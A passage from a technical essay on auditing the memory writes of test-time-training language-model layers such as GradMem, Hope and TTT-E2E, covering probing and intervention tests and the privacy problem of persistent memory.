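To test decoding, she trains a probe on other conversations and applies it to the matrix just after the correction. The probe should recover Quay Road from that matrix, but not from the matrix just before the correction or when she uses an unrelated key. It should also fail when she applies the same key to the memory of an unrelated conversation, which rules out the leak that may affect Aquino-Michaels's result.

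For the intervention, she replaces the correction's write with the corresponding write from the Mill Lane conversation and lets the model continue. If the assistant now puts Mill Lane on the form, the answer depends on that write. Swapping in a random write of the same size shouldn't produce Mill Lane, and the assistant's answers to unrelated questions should stay the same. She should repeat the swap with the address hidden from the attention layers, since they might otherwise supply Quay Road and hide the memory's contribution. Because the model spreads an address over many writes, she may have to swap a whole set of them to change the answer.

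She also has to check that the swap reached the model. Afendulev and colleagues warn that common software ignores a restored memory, without any error message, when the model processes several tokens at once. In one of their models, restoring the memory did not change the output scores at all until they fed in the question one token at a time. Without that check, they would have concluded that the memory contained nothing useful.

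The two tests can come out in four ways:

| Probe recovers Quay Road | Swap changes the form to Mill Lane | What she can say |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | the model stored the address here and used it for this answer |
| yes | no | the address is here, but she has no evidence that this answer depended on it |
| no | yes | the answer depends on this write, which may hold the address in another form or only help to find it |
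| no | no | nothing definite, since the probe may be too weak or another route may compensate |

None of these studies ran both tests on a fact from ordinary text in a released model. Given the results for Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear, swapping the write probably wouldn't change an exact address on the form as long as attention could still reach the original words. An instruction such as "answer only in French" would be a better first test case, because the memory has already been shown to control how the model responds to such instructions.

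## Update rules that are themselves learned

The sixth premise is that the designer set the update rule, rather than leaving it to be learned in training. An auditor can apply what she learns about one trained model to the next only to the extent that this premise holds.

In Sun and colleagues' sample code for a simple TTT layer, the designer chooses the loss, the kind of memory and the optimizer, and the outer loop learns the key, value and query projections. In later designs, the outer loop also learns gates and step sizes, and in many it learns the memory's initial state. The premise that the update rule is explicit therefore holds for the formula but not for the learned numbers that go into it.

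### Same formula, different memories

Sun and colleagues chose a low-rank projection for the value, reasoning that perhaps not everything in a token is worth remembering. Such a projection always discards some information. For example, one that maps vectors of 1,000 numbers to vectors of 100 sends at least 900 independent directions to zero.

Suppose a token's vector is (1, s, n), where the 1 marks a home address, s encodes the street and n the house number. Two models use the delta rule with η = 1 and take the first entry as the key. Model A's value projection returns s, and model B's returns n. The user corrects "14 Alder Street" to "16 Alder Street". Model B replaces 14 with 16. Model A's memory already returns Alder Street, so its residual is zero and it writes nothing. Both models followed the published rule, but model A's log has no record of the correction.

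If two tokens have the same key, value and gates, no delta-rule write can distinguish them, whatever the memory holds. Other heads and layers have their own projections, so the model may still store the difference elsewhere. An auditor can compute from the saved weights which directions a head's projections discard, but she still has to find out what those directions represent.

Trained models also show how much the outer loop matters. Kim and Kothari (2026), in *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models*, kept the update rules of LaCT and DeltaNet fixed and changed only how the slow weights were trained. They trained released models for 128 more optimizer steps on event logs from simulated text-game worlds. One version of each model learned only to predict the next token. The other also had to answer questions about events at least 4,096 tokens back, including questions about facts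 that had since changed, such as where a key is after someone has moved it.

On BABILong, which hides the facts needed for a question in long texts, the extra questions raised LaCT's score from 25.6% to 31.1% and DeltaNet's from 21.2% to 22.5%. The DeltaNet gain is small enough to be due to chance. Kim and Kothari also can't separate the effect of the delay from that of general practice at answering questions. They trained all the slow weights, so the improvement may come more from how the models read their memory than from how they write to it. Still, a short round of training changed what LaCT could answer from its context without changing the published formula.

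### GradMem: a learned starting point

*GradMem* relies on the outer loop more heavily. Its memory is a handful of vectors that the model reads as if they were the first tokens of its input. In the main experiments there are eight vectors of 128 numbers each. A write works like this:

1. The memory M starts at a learned value M₀.
2. The model predicts every token of the context from M and the tokens before it. The loss L is the total prediction error.
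3. The memory takes a gradient step, M ← M − α∇L(M), where α is the step size. The model's own weights don't change.
4. After one to five such steps over the whole context, the model answers questions from M alone, without the context.

This loss is easier to interpret than a key-value loss because it concerns actual words. The auditor can compare the probability of "Quay" under M₀ with its probability under the final memory to see how much the write helped. The loss also predicts performance fairly well here, since lower reconstruction error was associated with more correct answers. Some models improved when they took more steps than in training, whereas extra steps had made LaCT worse.

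Accuracy with 96 key-value pairs stored in the eight vectors was 88.4% after five steps and 32.6% after one. A memory of the same size that the model filled in a forward pass, without gradients, reached 12.9%.

The gradient steps work only because the outer loop trains M₀ and the model's weights to account for the effects of those steps. It normally does this by differentiating through them. *GradMem* tests a version without this second-order signal but with the same inner loss and optimizer. With 16 pairs and one step, removing the signal lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 3.0%. An auditor who had only the inner loss and optimizer could not tell the two versions apart.

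The loss also doesn't fully describe what the memory stores. It weights keys and values equally, but the finished memory reconstructs values better than keys. This is probably because each question contains the key and the correct answer is the value, so the outer loop provides little incentive to preserve keys.

### Hope: a memory that changes its own rule

In Hope, the model from the Nested Learning paper, even the projections change as the model reads. Behrouz and colleagues replace the fixed projections for keys, values, step sizes and forgetting with four more memories, M_k, M_v, M_η and M_α, alongside the main memory M_mem. For each token x:

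1. The four memories produce the ingredients of the write: k = M_k(x), v = M_v(x), η = M_η(x) and α = M_α(x), where α is the share of old content to keep.
2. The main memory answers the query, M_mem(q). The query comes from a fixed matrix, q = W_q x.
3. Every memory M, including the main one, computes its own target from the value: v̂ = M(v).
4. Every memory then updates itself, with the squared error between M(k) and v̂ as the loss L:

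M ← M(αI − ηkkᵀ) − η∇L(M; k, v̂)

The outer loop learns W_q and the starting state of each memory. As in Titans, the layer works in chunks, so it computes the quantities used in a whole chunk's updates from the state at the start of that chunk.

The paper leaves an auditor with questions about the running rule. The formula in step 4 is for matrices, but Hope's memories are two-layer networks. It is also unclear whether the query projection is updated. The text says that only this projection stays fixed, but the list of memories to update includes one for queries, and one ablation stops adapting it.

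Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionHOPE*, built an image model from the matrix version, which is easier to analyze. Because each memory generates its own target, the gradient contains M itself, and the whole update becomes a multiplication:

M ← M T, where T = αI − η(2k − v)kᵀ

The same T applies to all five memories, so an auditor can summarize their changes in a single running product. But the product always starts from the learned initial state. No term adds a token's value separately, so a memory that started at zero would stay at zero, and the division by surviving value that explained reads in Gated DeltaNet doesn't apply here.

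A small example shows how the rule shifts. Leave out normalization, and hold α at 1 and η at 0.5. Let M_k start as the identity matrix and M_v as a quarter turn, [[0, −1], [1, 0]]. The token (1, 0) then has key (1, 0) and value (0, 1), which gives

T = [[0, 0], [0.5, 1]]

After the update, the same token has value (−0.5, 0) and key (0, 0.5), which is perpendicular to its old key. If the user repeated her address word for word, this layer would write a different target at a different place. Keys in a trained model may drift much less than in this extreme example, but they can't drift at all if the projection is fixed.

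Self-modification seems to help. In Behrouz and colleagues' ablation, fixing the key projection raised Hope's perplexity from 12.24 to 13.77, and fixing the value projection raised it to 13.90. Hope also solved every task in a set of formal-language tests, including deciding whether a string has an even number of ones, while DeltaNet failed most of the ones that require tracking state.

Letting a memory set its own step size creates a feedback loop in which the memory can amplify its next change. Peng and colleagues had to cap the step size, and training broke down early without the main cap. Holding all four rule-producing memories in their model fixed lowered image-classification accuracy only from 82.3% to 81.7%, so for some tasks a designer could keep a fixed rule with little loss of accuracy.

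*What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) distinguishes changes to a local rule, a control structure, the mechanism that makes the changes, and the criterion for judging them. Hope changes its local rule (keys and step sizes) and its targets, but the mechanism in step 4 stays as the designers wrote it. An auditor with the code and a full log can still recompute every write, but can't assume that keys and values mean the same thing throughout a conversation.

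### TTT-E2E: a clearer loss and no address

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) drops the key-value loss. Its model, TTT-E2E, is a Transformer whose attention reaches back only 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, the model updates the MLP layers in the last quarter of its blocks with a gradient step on the ordinary next-token prediction loss. Each of these blocks also has a second MLP that these updates don't change, which protects what the model learned in training. The outer loop trains the starting weights so that the model predicts well after the updates.

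Each write now has a clear purpose, which is to make similar text easier to predict. There is no learned target to decode, and surprise has its everyday meaning, because a high loss means the model gave the actual next token a low probability. The clearer loss also worked better. At 760 million parameters, a version with key-value losses had a prediction loss of 2.819, barely below the 2.827 of a model without a memory. Switching to next-token prediction lowered the loss to 2.806.

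The slow weights matter just as much. In a small test on a Transformer without attention, Tandon and colleagues applied the same kind of gradient steps to two models. The steps hardly helped the model trained in the ordinary way, but they brought the other, whose outer-loop training had accounted for them, close to the performance of full attention.

Locating what a write stored is much harder in TTT-E2E than with a delta rule, where each write has a key that the auditor can query. In TTT-E2E, the error at the end of the network flows back through the upper blocks and changes all the selected MLPs at once. In the 760-million-parameter model, each write changes 88 million parameters across six blocks, using gradients averaged over 1,000 tokens. The auditor can rerun the model without one step and compare its predictions, but no part of the change stores only the corrected address.

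The writes may not preserve an exact address anyway. At 3 billion parameters, TTT-E2E predicted text better than full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens, and it processed the longest texts 2.7 times as fast. NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory* (2026), a post by two of the researchers, puts the speedup at 35 times for 2 million tokens. Retrieval of a hidden passkey was another matter:

| Length of text | Share inside the 8,000-token window | Full attention | Window only, no writes | TTT-E2E |
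|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 50% | 100% | 50% | 46% |
| 32,000 | 25% | 100% | 26% | 24% |
| 64,000 | 12.5% | 100% | 13% | 13% |
| 128,000 | 6% | 99% | 7% | 6% |

The scores almost match the share of the text that attention can still reach, so the writes apparently contributed nothing to exact recall. Tandon and colleagues accept this because they designed the memory to compress text and leave out details.

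Better prediction isn't clear evidence that a model's memory updates are useful. TTT-E2E already beat full attention within the first 1,000 tokens, before its first weight update. Tandon and colleagues suggest that this is because its starting weights only have to suit the current batch, since later updates will adapt the model to later text. The model also trains on its own output once it has generated a full batch, so a wrong address in one of its replies would become training data.

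*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) describes a method between the two extremes. It also writes into the MLPs of an existing language model, but each adapted layer has its own key and target. The key is the activity inside the MLP, and the target is the layer's input at the next token, passed through a learned matrix. This keeps an address for each write while tying its content to prediction. When Ouyang and colleagues replaced the target with a blend of several neighboring tokens and changed nothing else, scores on the RULER retrieval tasks fell by at least five points at every length. However, the update rule differs between training, which uses additive writes, and inference, which solves one regression over at most the last 8,192 tokens of the prompt.

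### Whether the opacity has only moved

This supports an objection to auditing by update rule. The formula η(v − Wk)kᵀ is transparent, but v is a learned projection of a vector that every lower layer helped to compute. In GradMem, the gradient passes through an entire language model. On this view, the network is still hard to understand, because an explicit rule only moves the difficulty from the write into the slow weights.

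The best reply is that slow weights stay fixed and every session shares them, so the auditor can study them once. For a delta-rule model, she would identify which directions each value projection discards, train probes to decode the values, and test how later layers use what they read. This is a lot of work, since the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 has 768 memory matrices, but the results would apply to every conversation. Each session would then require only the log and the checks on particular writes.

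This reply is partly convincing for a layer with fixed projections. One study of the slow weights can serve many sessions, but someone still has to understand those weights, and the probes tried so far have had mixed success. Results she computes from the weights alone, such as a discarded direction, hold for any text, but a probe that worked on sample conversations could fail on an unusual one. She also has to repeat the study after each round of fine-tuning, given how much 128 optimizer steps changed LaCT.

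How much she can study once depends on the design:

| Design | Fixed across sessions | Changes during reading |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | projections and the weights that compute gates | one matrix per head |
| GradMem | the whole language model and M₀ | a few memory vectors |
| TTT-E2E | attention, the other MLPs, and all starting weights | MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks |
| Hope | query projection and all starting states | the main memory and the memories that produce keys, values and gates |

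The reply starts to fail when the rule changes during use. In Hope, the auditor can study the starting key memory, but by the ten-thousandth token the layer uses a different one. If the memory is a matrix, she can partly solve this problem. The current key is M_k P x, where M_k is the starting key memory and P is the product of all the updates so far, so the layer treats the token x as the original layer would have treated Px. She could apply her earlier findings to Px, provided it resembles the vectors she studied. This doesn't work for Hope's two-layer memories. TTT-E2E has a milder form of the problem, because a probe trained on its last blocks may stop working after a hundred writes have changed them.

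Auditing faces a more serious problem if the memory persists across sessions, so that each conversation starts from the state the previous one left. Two users of the same model would then start with different weights, and a study of the released model would not exactly describe either user's version. For each user, the auditor would need either a saved state or an unbroken log going back to the first session.

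Designers have reasons to want this. Tandon and colleagues cite earlier work on a robot that learned from its own video stream and improved much more when its weights were never reset. Behrouz and colleagues argue for models with no clear boundary between training and use. Hope's second component, a chain of MLP blocks, is a step toward this because some blocks update often, while those that update rarely keep older knowledge.

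They present it as an advantage that knowledge lost from one block can survive in another and later return. For someone who has asked a company to delete her old address, that would be a defect. Even after an auditor confirmed that a fast block no longer held the address, a slower block could restore it.
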